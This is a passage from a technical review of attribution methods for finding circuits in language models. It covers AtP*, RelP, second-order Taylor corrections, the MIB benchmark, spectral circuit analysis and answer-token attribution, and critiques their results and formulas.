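Saturated attention is the more common cause. An attention head compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier one to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. As one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a key's score is 6 above the others, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and patching the key lowers its score to 2 below them, which gives it a weight of 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.02.

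AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. This correction accounted for most of the improvement.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components, which can turn a small error in one effect into a large error in their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear estimate overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

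To catch components whose effects nearly cancel, AtP\* adds a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. A component whose effects nearly cancel will get a large score in at least some of the repeats. To check this explanation, the AtP\* paper reports the ratio of direct to total effect for the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected. In two cases the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

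Neither remedy helps with saturation elsewhere in the model, such as in the MLPs. *AtP* therefore adds a step after exact patching of the top-ranked components. The researcher patches random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

### RelP and circuits of neurons

Relevance patching (RelP) changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. It writes each operation as an input multiplied by a factor and holds the factor at its value from the actual run. For normalization of the residual stream, the fixed factor is the scale, as in direct logit attribution. For attention, it is the attention pattern, and for SiLU, a common activation function that multiplies its input *x* by a sigmoid of *x*, it is the sigmoid. Where two activations multiply each other, as in the MLPs of many recent models, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the same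 credit twice. The forward pass is unchanged, and the score is still the activation difference times the gradient.

For 1 − exp(−*a*), this treatment replaces the curve's slope at the clean point with the slope of a line from the origin to that point, which is 0.98/4, or 0.245. Multiplying by the activation change of −4 gives −0.98, exactly the true effect. The match depends on the corrupted value being 0. If it were 2, the true effect would be −0.12 and the score −0.49. So RelP avoids near-zero scores for saturated components but can overestimate their effects. Because it holds the attention pattern fixed, it also gives components no credit for changing where a head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in the indirect object circuit.

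*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to re-examine whether circuits of neurons are small enough to interpret. Many researchers had concluded that they weren't, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. SAEs take extra training, and their imperfect reconstructions leave an error term that nobody can interpret.

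Arora and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair of prompts differed in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". The prompts covered four sentence types, from bare subjects to subjects followed by a relative clause. For each type, they scored components on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs, replacing each component outside the circuit with its mean activation. They measured faithfulness and completeness, which here means how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

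Earlier comparisons mostly treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations inside the MLP, before the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. The activation function acts on each of these separately, so they are more plausible units of computation. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

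The count of 200 is low partly because the comparison covered one type of component at a time, so the attention heads kept working normally while the MLP neurons were tested, and partly because agreement is a simple task with short template sentences. The comparison with SAEs is still fair, since the SAE circuits had the same advantages. The finding also suggests that part of the case against neurons came from poor attribution scores and the choice of activations rather than from the neurons themselves.

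### A second-order correction

Instead of sampling more points, one can measure how the metric curves at the starting point. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the linear estimate. With *g* for the gradient and δ for the activation difference, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{E}_2 = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where *H*, the Hessian, records how each entry of the gradient changes as each entry of the activation changes. The full matrix would be far too large to compute, but the formula needs only its product with δ. A second backward pass, which differentiates *g* · δ, supplies that product.

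The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning sign. Zhang and Wang call it the reliability score:

$$R = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert g \cdot \delta \rvert}$$

An *R* near 0 means the linear estimate is probably sound, and an *R* near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the saturation example, the correction term is −0.15 and *R* is 2, which correctly indicates that the linear estimate is unreliable. The corrected estimate is still only −0.22, because a single step doesn't account for the steep part of the curve far from the clean point. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and applies the correction in each. With five steps, it gives −0.90.

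They attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which differs from the explanation behind AtP\*. They measured the curvature of the whole network's response to changes in individual neurons and compared it with the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

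For each method, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 18.1%, the one-step correction 12.0% and the five-step correction 3.0%. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19.8%, 8.4% and 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, however, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps brought it down only to 18.0%. Every method did poorly on factual recall. In Gemma 2 2B, five steps reduced the error only from 51.7% to 40.7%.

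Such an error can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect object task by exact patching, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would omit it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. They describe it as a duplicate-token head, although it is a previous-token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

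The correction matters mainly for heads near the cutoff. It barely changed the rank correlation with exact patching across all 144 heads, which went from 0.568 to 0.567, but it raised overlap with the true top 20 from 95% to 100%. The correction might therefore help a lot in deciding whether a particular head belongs in the circuit, though it would add little for a researcher who wants a broad picture.

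The reliability score detects large errors with high sensitivity but low precision. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose relative error was above 50%, but only 36% of flagged components had errors that large. It flagged 40% of all components, which would then need a correction or an exact patch.

The five-step correction saves time only if many components share the same backward passes. Running it separately for each head takes ten backward passes per head, while patching the head directly gives the exact effect in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a way to share the passes, which gets every component's correction from one product of the Hessian with all the activation differences. But that product also includes interactions between components, which patching a single component would not produce.

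Their comparison with AtP\* should also be read with some caution, because they had to write their own version of AtP\* and their description of GradDrop does not match the original procedure. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, they report errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for the one-step correction. On neurons, the corresponding errors are 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. Even so, the weak result for AtP\* on neurons is to be expected, since its attention correction does not improve the estimates for neurons.

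### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these papers uses its own tasks and measures. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, provides a common test. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the standard ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version, because a different corruption would in effect define a different task. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the resulting circuits for scoring on a private test set, which for the indirect object task contains new names and objects.

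A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. MIB computes the faithfulness *f* of each circuit and plots it against *k*, the proportion of edges in the circuit. Two scores summarize the curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits match the full model at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If the circuits favour the correct answer twice as strongly as the model does at every size, CPR is 2 and CMD is 1. Leaving out components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, therefore raises CPR but may worsen CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for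 finding what supports a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits. The area is taken over *k* itself, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of it, although those are the ones people might be able to read. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where the benchmark draws a straight line between two measurements. This is why random rankings get a CMD of about 0.75, which is the score of a method whose circuits recover nothing with up to half of the edges and everything with all of them.

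*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that an interpretability workshop ran on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. The table gives private-test scores for the settings that the top two entries share, with CPR before CMD.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
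|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 / – | 1.21 / – | 0.85 / – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Sign filtering and joint selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

The hybrid ensemble had the best CPR in all three settings. It averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The other leading entry uses EAP-IG's scores but selects edges differently. It recomputes the scores on resampled training data, discards edges whose scores keep changing sign, and chooses the remaining edges jointly by integer programming instead of one at a time. This gave it especially good CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, worse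 than plain EAP's 0.09. A third entry, which scored entire paths from input to output, reached a CPR of 2.24 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen 2.5.

In this table, EAP-IG has a higher CPR on Qwen 2.5 than exact patching, which directly measures the edge effects that attribution patching estimates. Exact patching tests each edge in an otherwise intact model, while a circuit has to work with most other edges corrupted. EAP-IG computes gradients on partly corrupted inputs, which may be closer to that situation. Estimating the effects of single edges more accurately therefore does not necessarily identify a better circuit.

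Arora and colleagues have since found RelP to be the best attribution method on MIB, and Zhang and Wang have reported that their five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings on the public test set. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, for example, the correction had a CPR of 2.24, compared with 1.83 for EAP-IG. The exception was the same task in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG reached 3.29 and the correction 2.15. Zhang and Wang did not test RelP, so the leading methods of 2026 have not been compared directly. For most purposes EAP-IG remains a sensible baseline. Plain EAP is risky because it can perform poorly in some models, such as Qwen 2.5, where its CPR was 0.26.

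### Attribution without a corrupted prompt

Every method in the table relies on a matched corrupted prompt, if only to test the circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks components without one. SCA starts from 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, then averages the gradients over the paraphrases of each example. Averaging should remove most of the part of the gradient that depends on the wording and leave the part that depends on the task.

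SCA then treats each layer's attention heads as one block and its MLP matrices as another. Within a block, singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in the gradients across examples. SCA scores each head without using activation differences. It multiplies how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across examples by the share of the main directions that falls on that head's weights, adjusted for the number of those weights.

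On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues patched heads in order of rank and measured how quickly the behaviour changed. With SCA's ranking, it changed about as quickly as with EAP's and EAP-IG's on most tasks, but more slowly on gendered pronouns, people's professions and a version of Greater-Than with prices. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did worse than SCA on every task, and ranking them by the consistency of the gradients' direction was often no better than chance, so the decomposition seems to matter. The number of paraphrases made little difference; on the indirect object task, two worked about as well as fifteen.

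On the indirect object task, SCA matches EAP-IG at the top of the ranking but falls short further down. All ten of its highest-ranked heads belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as do EAP-IG's, and it ranks the name movers higher, at an average position of 2.3 compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. Over the full ranking, however, SCA's average precision is 0.694, while the EAP methods score between 0.86 and 0.89 and chance is about 0.18. The gap comes mostly from induction and duplicate-token heads, which the EAP methods find between roughly the 15th and 50th places and SCA does not.

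The lack of activation differences is a plausible reason that SCA misses the duplicate-token and induction heads. A weight's gradient is the product of the activation that enters it and the gradient at its output, so SCA does use activations, but only their raw values. It can detect that the answer is sensitive to a head, but has no direct way to detect that the head behaves differently when a different name occurs twice. The duplicate-token and induction heads signal that repetition. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation by adding a corrupted prompt to SCA.

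SCA also keeps a contrast in its loss, which for the indirect object task is the logit difference between the two names. Arora and colleagues likewise kept a contrast when they dropped the paired prompts and measured each neuron's activation from zero. They scored neurons by the difference between two verb forms and again found that neurons gave sparse circuits. So a second prompt is not essential for finding components that act close to the output, as long as the metric compares two answers. For earlier components that distinguish the two conditions, the evidence from the indirect object task favours keeping the activation difference.

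## Answer tokens as the contrast

Attribution patching multiplies an activation difference by a gradient. Saurez and colleagues keep the activation difference between a clean and a corrupted prompt but replace the gradient with a direction from the answer tokens, so their method needs no backward pass. To get this direction for the circuit that completes "The capital of France is", they run the model on "Paris" alone and on "Rome" alone and subtract one result from the other. The method relies on a strong claim about how language models work, which they call the Circuit Fingerprint hypothesis.

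### The Circuit Fingerprint hypothesis

A model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so the components that recall the capital of France exist even when the prompt has nothing to do with capitals. Saurez and colleagues infer that "Paris" also passes through these components when it is an input token. In their example, "The answer is Paris. The capital of Italy is", they expect "Paris" to engage the capital-recall circuit though it is irrelevant to the question, and perhaps to suppress "Rome".

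Formally, a component belongs to the circuit that distinguishes two answers if and only if it responds differently to the two answer tokens when the model processes each in isolation. For example, a component that responds identically to "Paris" and "Rome" cannot be in the circuit that distinguishes them.

One reason for doubt is that a language model answers the question at the position of "is", where it predicts "Paris". At the position of "Paris", it predicts the token after that. The two computations might share components, but using the same weights at both positions doesn't guarantee that they do.

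### Scoring components

The component scores take four forward passes:

1. Run the model on "Paris" alone and on "Rome" alone, and subtract the last-layer residual stream for "Rome" from the one for "Paris". The result, Δ*r*, is the target direction.
2. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the change Δ*o_c* in each component's activation at the final position.
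3. Map the target direction into each component's own space, using the component's output matrix *W_c*.
4. Take the dot product of the mapped direction and the change.

$$\hat{t}_c = \frac{W_c^{\top}\,\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \qquad\qquad S_c = \Delta o_c \cdot \hat{t}_c$$

Here Δ*o_c* is the change before the output matrix. Saurez and colleagues argue that the third step avoids noise from that matrix, but the score equals the ordinary component share, and only the direction is new.

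Even the direction partly overlaps with the one used in direct logit difference attribution, which is the difference between the two tokens' vectors in the output matrix. The experiments use GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B, which all use the same vector for a token's embedding and its output score. The difference between the isolated tokens therefore contains the logit-difference direction from the start, and the layers add their outputs to it. Saurez and colleagues did not test the output-matrix vectors as a control, so some or all of the method's success could come from the logit-difference direction.

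The score also doesn't measure what the hypothesis is about, because a component could respond identically to "Paris" and "Rome" in isolation and still get the highest score, as long as its output changes between the two prompts along Δ*r*. Saurez and colleagues ran a more direct test on one indirect object prompt, "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", comparing the heads' outputs at each position with their outputs for the isolated answer tokens. The strongest matches were in layers 9 to 11 at the final "to", and EAP-IG picked out the same heads. The heads showed a similar pattern at "gave", perhaps because the sentence could have continued "gave Mary a bottle".

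The hypothesis should work for the name movers, which are in layers 9 to 11, because a token with nothing before it can attend only to itself. Each head then copies whatever it would copy if it attended fully to that token. Wang and colleagues simulated nearly this situation. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, applied a head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An isolated name therefore reveals the heads that copy names, but this result doesn't extend to heads that determine which name to copy.

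### Dividing a head's credit among query, key and value

To credit components that act through later ones, Saurez and colleagues score edges. They first calculate each earlier component's share of a head's query, key and value inputs. For the key input of head *j*, the share of component *i* is

$$R_{i \to j}^{K} = \frac{\Delta o_i \cdot W_K^{(j)} \Delta k^{(j)}}{\Delta r^{(\ell_j)} \cdot W_K^{(j)} \Delta k^{(j)}}$$

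where Δ*k* is the difference in the head's key and Δ*r* the whole difference in the residual stream at the head's layer. The numerator is the part of the relevant change that *i* supplies, and the denominator is the total. The shares add up to 1 if both come from the same pair of runs.

The paper takes Δ*k* from the answer tokens in one place and from the prompts in another. If Δ*k* comes from the prompts, the denominator is the squared length of the key difference, apart from normalization, and can't be negative. If it comes from the answer tokens, the denominator can be close to zero, so a component with a tiny effect can get a very large share.

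The next step is to decide how much each of the three inputs matters. Saurez and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They run the head with every combination of clean and corrupted inputs, eight in all, and measure its output along the target direction each time. An input's Shapley value is the average gain from switching it from corrupted to clean, over all the orders in which one could switch the three. For the query this gives

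$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}(S_Q - S_\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

where the subscripts of *S* list the clean inputs.

Suppose a head scores 0 with all inputs corrupted, 2 with only the query clean, and 6 with both the query and values clean. Clean values alone add nothing, and the key makes no difference. The query alone adds 2, and the remaining 4 requires both the query and the values. The Shapley rule splits that 4 equally, so the query gets 4, the values get 2 and the key gets 0. The three shares always add up to the head's total change, which is 6 here.

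In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the name movers' credit goes mostly to their queries, where the S-inhibition heads act on them. The S-inhibition heads' own credit goes mostly to their keys, whereas in Nanda's edge scores S-inhibition head 8.6 received its information through its values. The two methods measure different things. S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", but the Shapley calculation counts only the part of their output along the "Mary" minus "John" direction, so it may be dividing up credit for a side effect.

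Saurez and colleagues also group the heads by the sign of their contribution. They place duplicate-token heads, previous-token heads and negative name movers in the negative group and say that these heads suppress incorrect completions, but the negative name movers actually suppress the correct completion.

### Passing importance backwards

The last step combines these quantities into an edge score,

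$$E_{i \to j} = T_j \left( \phi_Q R_{i \to j}^{Q} + \phi_K R_{i \to j}^{K} + \phi_V R_{i \to j}^{V} \right)$$

where *T_j* is the total importance of head *j*. An MLP has only one input, so its edge score is its importance times the share. The algorithm begins by setting every component's total importance to its direct score. It then goes from the last layer to the first. At each component *j* it scores the edges from all earlier components, and for each earlier component *i* it adds *E* × *T_j* to *T_i*.

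The printed algorithm counts the downstream component's importance twice, since *E* already includes *T_j*. Suppose a head has a total importance of 3 and an earlier component supplies half of its input. That component should receive 1.5, which is the edge score, but the algorithm multiplies this score by 3 and adds 4.5. If the head's importance were 0.2, the component should receive 0.1 but would get only 0.02. If it were −3, the component should receive −1.5 but would get +4.5, so the algorithm would credit it for feeding a head that works against the answer. The errors also compound, because the wrong totals pass through the same step in earlier layers.

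There may be a third factor. The algorithm refers to Shapley "ratios", which suggests values scaled to add up to 1, but the Shapley values in the formula add up to the head's whole change in score. Without scaling, the component in the example would get 13.5.

Dropping one factor of *T_j* and scaling the Shapley values would fix the procedure, and the experiment code may already do this. If the code follows the printed version, the rankings give too much weight to whatever feeds the few strongest heads.

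### Circuit results

Saurez and colleagues compared their circuits with those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. They left out multiple choice for GPT-2 small, which can't do the task. The table gives CPR (higher is better) before CMD (0 is best). The paper prints four of the multiple-choice CPRs as percentages, but they appear here as fractions.

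| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.02 |
| Indirect object | OPT-1.3B | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.50 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.91 / 0.09 |
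| Agreement | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.96 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.06 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.05 |
| Agreement | OPT-1.3B | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.92 / 0.09 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.13 |
| Multiple choice | OPT-1.3B | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.07 |

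On CMD, the answer-token method does worse than EAP-IG in all eleven settings. It does worse than EAP in seven, ties in three and does better in one, the indirect object task in Qwen. Its average CMD is 0.06, compared with 0.05 for EAP and 0.03 for EAP-IG. The gap is clear for agreement in OPT-1.3B, where its CMD is 0.05 and both gradient methods have 0.01. Saurez and colleagues say they aimed only to show that answer tokens contain the necessary information, not to beat these methods. They attribute part of the gap to their simplifications.

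The CPR of 1.50 and the CMD of 0.00 given for EAP-IG cannot both be correct. A CPR of 1.50 means that faithfulness averages 0.5 above the ideal, so CMD would have to be at least 0.5.

The other CPRs are surprisingly close to 1. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues reported a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG, compared with 0.97 in this table. They build a separate circuit for each measure, choosing the edges with the highest scores for CPR and the highest absolute scores for CMD. If Saurez and colleagues used absolute scores for both, edges that work against the answer would stay in the circuit and lower CPR. This would not explain all the differences, since EAP's CMD on the same task in Qwen is 0.05 here and 0.15 in the benchmark.

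Still, the answer-token circuits are far better than chance, which is a CMD of about 0.7. They also seem much better than those of information flow routes, a method in the benchmark that scores an edge by how similar the upstream output is to the downstream input. That method uses neither gradients nor a contrast, and its CMD on the indirect object task was 0.42 in GPT-2 small and 0.69 in Qwen. The comparison is rough because the evaluations differ, but it suggests that similarity scores become useful once they measure a contrast.

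None of this establishes the "if and only if". Circuits with different components can have similar CMDs, especially because the measure gives most of its weight to large circuits, and the evidence that the methods find the same heads is mostly visual. Even identical rankings would only show that the two scores agree. To test the hypothesis, one would measure how differently each component responds to the isolated tokens, compare this with the effect of patching that component, and look for components where one is large and the other small.

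### What the steering experiments add

Saurez and colleagues present steering as the causal test of their hypothesis. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They argue that if answer tokens identify the pathways that produce an answer, the same directions should also control the answer.

On 100 indirect object prompts, they used directions from the answer tokens to push the attention heads in their circuit towards the wrong name. At full strength, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.014 and the logit difference to −4.07. Activation patching with corrupted inputs lowered them to 0 and −7.34. The directions clearly affect the answer, but pushing late heads along the answer-token direction should change the logits in almost any case, because that direction contains the logit-difference direction.

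For their main result, Saurez and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B towards five emotions on 100 prompts, some factual and some subjective, and used a separate classifier to identify the emotion of each response. Steering produced the intended emotion 69.8% of the time on average, with large variation, compared with 53.1% for instructions such as "Answer with joy".

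| Emotion | Instruction | Steering | Factual accuracy when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Sadness | 53.1% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Surprise | 32.7% | 79.6% | 93% |
| Disgust | 75.5% | 67.3% | 78% |
| Anger | 55.1% | 24.5% | 96% |

Steering did worse than instructions for disgust and much worse for anger. Factual accuracy averaged 89.6% with steering and 90.1% with instructions, but steering toward sadness or disgust sometimes corrupted names, as when one steered model called Alexander Graham Bell "Alexander Bonniweeper".

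The basic problem with this experiment as evidence for the circuit claim is that the directions don't come from answer tokens. Joy has no single answer token, so Saurez and colleagues took the directions from the instructions themselves. They then steered the 25 heads whose outputs aligned best with these directions, a number they chose because it performed well. The experiment shows that instruction-derived directions can steer tone, which may be useful in practice, but it doesn't test whether isolated answers reveal the components that produce them.

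There was also no comparison with randomly chosen heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter model towards truthful answers by editing 16 of its 1,024 heads. When they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the 16 heads that a standard method had identified as encoding truthfulness. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. But with simpler edits that just add the difference between two averages, the identified heads did much better than random ones. The emotion edits are closer to these simpler ones, so a comparison with random heads might have supported the method.

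*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or that it was the best place to edit. A behaviour can also be easy to steer along one direction without having a compact circuit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared two tasks in which editing one or two dimensions of the residual stream redirected the model's later computation. In one task, ablating a single attention edge removed 94% of the measured effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four edges accounted for 68.7%. Reading and writing may therefore involve the same structure for some behaviours but not others.

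### What an isolated token leaves out

"Mary" and "John" on their own contain no repetition, so a duplicate-token head has nothing to detect. The head must still attend to something, and its output will probably differ slightly between the two names. Taken literally, the hypothesis would include this head in the circuit, along with nearly every other component in the model. With a threshold, the head might be included or excluded, but for reasons unrelated to its role.

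In a multiple-choice question about the colour of a banana, the circuit has to find which option names the right colour, but answer tokens such as "A" and "D" contain no information about colour on their own. A model can also produce the same token, "Paris", by recalling a capital, copying a name or translating a word. Any information about which circuit produced the answer must therefore come from the pair of prompts.

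Being first in the sequence also changes how the model processes a token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. More than 98% of the tokens developed extremely large activations in a few dimensions. An early layer creates these values, and a late layer cancels them. In between, they dominate the normalized input to each component so heavily that the input is almost identical for different tokens. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's hidden state hardly varied between inputs once the large values had appeared.

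The middle layers may therefore process "Paris" and "Rome" almost identically, even though the difference survives in the residual stream and reappears near the output. If so, the target direction would mainly reflect the embeddings and the first and last layers. The four models in the circuit experiments are smaller than the ones in these studies, and Saurez and colleagues don't say whether they put a start token before the answer. A start token would occupy the first position instead and probably avoid much of the problem.

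The edge scores ignore normalization. This may matter little for direct contributions, since Wang and colleagues found similar results with several approximations of the final rescaling. It matters more for edges, because each head receives a rescaled input and a component's share of the raw stream can differ from its share of what the head uses.

The restriction to the final position is more serious. Nine of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit (the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads) act at earlier positions. A name mover's query comes from the final position, but the key and value it uses come from the position of "Mary". The method can trace the query back to the components that produced it, but not the key or value. A large circuit can still include the earlier heads, and including an edge restores it at every position, which may be why the overall scores hold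 up.

### Answers that are not a single token

All three benchmark tasks are designed to have single-token answers. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name in their indirect object data is a single token in all their models, and they left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic circuits because both split numbers into digits.

When an answer has several tokens, it isn't obvious which one to run. For "Buenos Aires", the last token contains the most information about the city, but the model selects its answer when it predicts the first. "New York" and "New Orleans" have the same first token, so using it would give a target direction of zero. Some single tokens are also ambiguous without the prompt, such as "Jordan", which could be a country or a person.

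Other behaviours have no fixed answer. For example, a model can begin a refusal or word a correct explanation in many ways. A researcher could average over several openings, but the direction would then depend on which openings they thought of. Instruction prefixes avoid this problem by contrasting two ways of asking. However, the resulting direction reflects how the model represents the request, which may involve different components from those that carry it out.

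## Animate and inanimate verbs as contrasting sets

When no single token is the right answer, researchers can still use a contrast if they define both sides by meaning. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between beings that can act on purpose and things that can't. They studied how models continue passive sentences. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. "Inspected" therefore counts as an animate verb and "flooded" as an inanimate one, although the labels describe the noun that should come next.

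### Verbs, prompts and metric

Every prompt has the form "The [patient] was [verb] by the", where the patient is the person or thing acted on. GPT 5.4 proposed ten groups of words from areas such as vehicles, law and cooking. Each group had 20 patients, 10 animate verbs and 10 inanimate verbs. For human patients, its instructions included "rescued" and "arrested" as examples of animate verbs and "crushed" and "blinded" as examples of inanimate ones. Combining each patient with every pairing of an animate and an inanimate verb from its group produced 20,000 prompt pairs. The animate version is the clean prompt and the inanimate version is the corrupted one.

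Punzo and colleagues then used a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, to filter out prompts that didn't make sense, which left 16,305 pairs. They kept the 9,532 in which the patient and the verb are each a single token in all four models they studied: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

To measure a model's preference, they compared two sets of 400 to 450 nouns. The animate set *A* contains only words for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", and the inanimate set *I* contains words for events, substances, objects and the like. The metric is the difference between the average logits:

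$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{logit}(a \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

Averaging keeps associations between particular words from dominating. For example, "The ship was maneuvered by the" makes "captain" more likely than "lawyer", though both are people. Averaging also gives a single target direction even though no one noun is the correct answer. This direction is the mean output vector of the animate nouns minus that of the inanimate ones.

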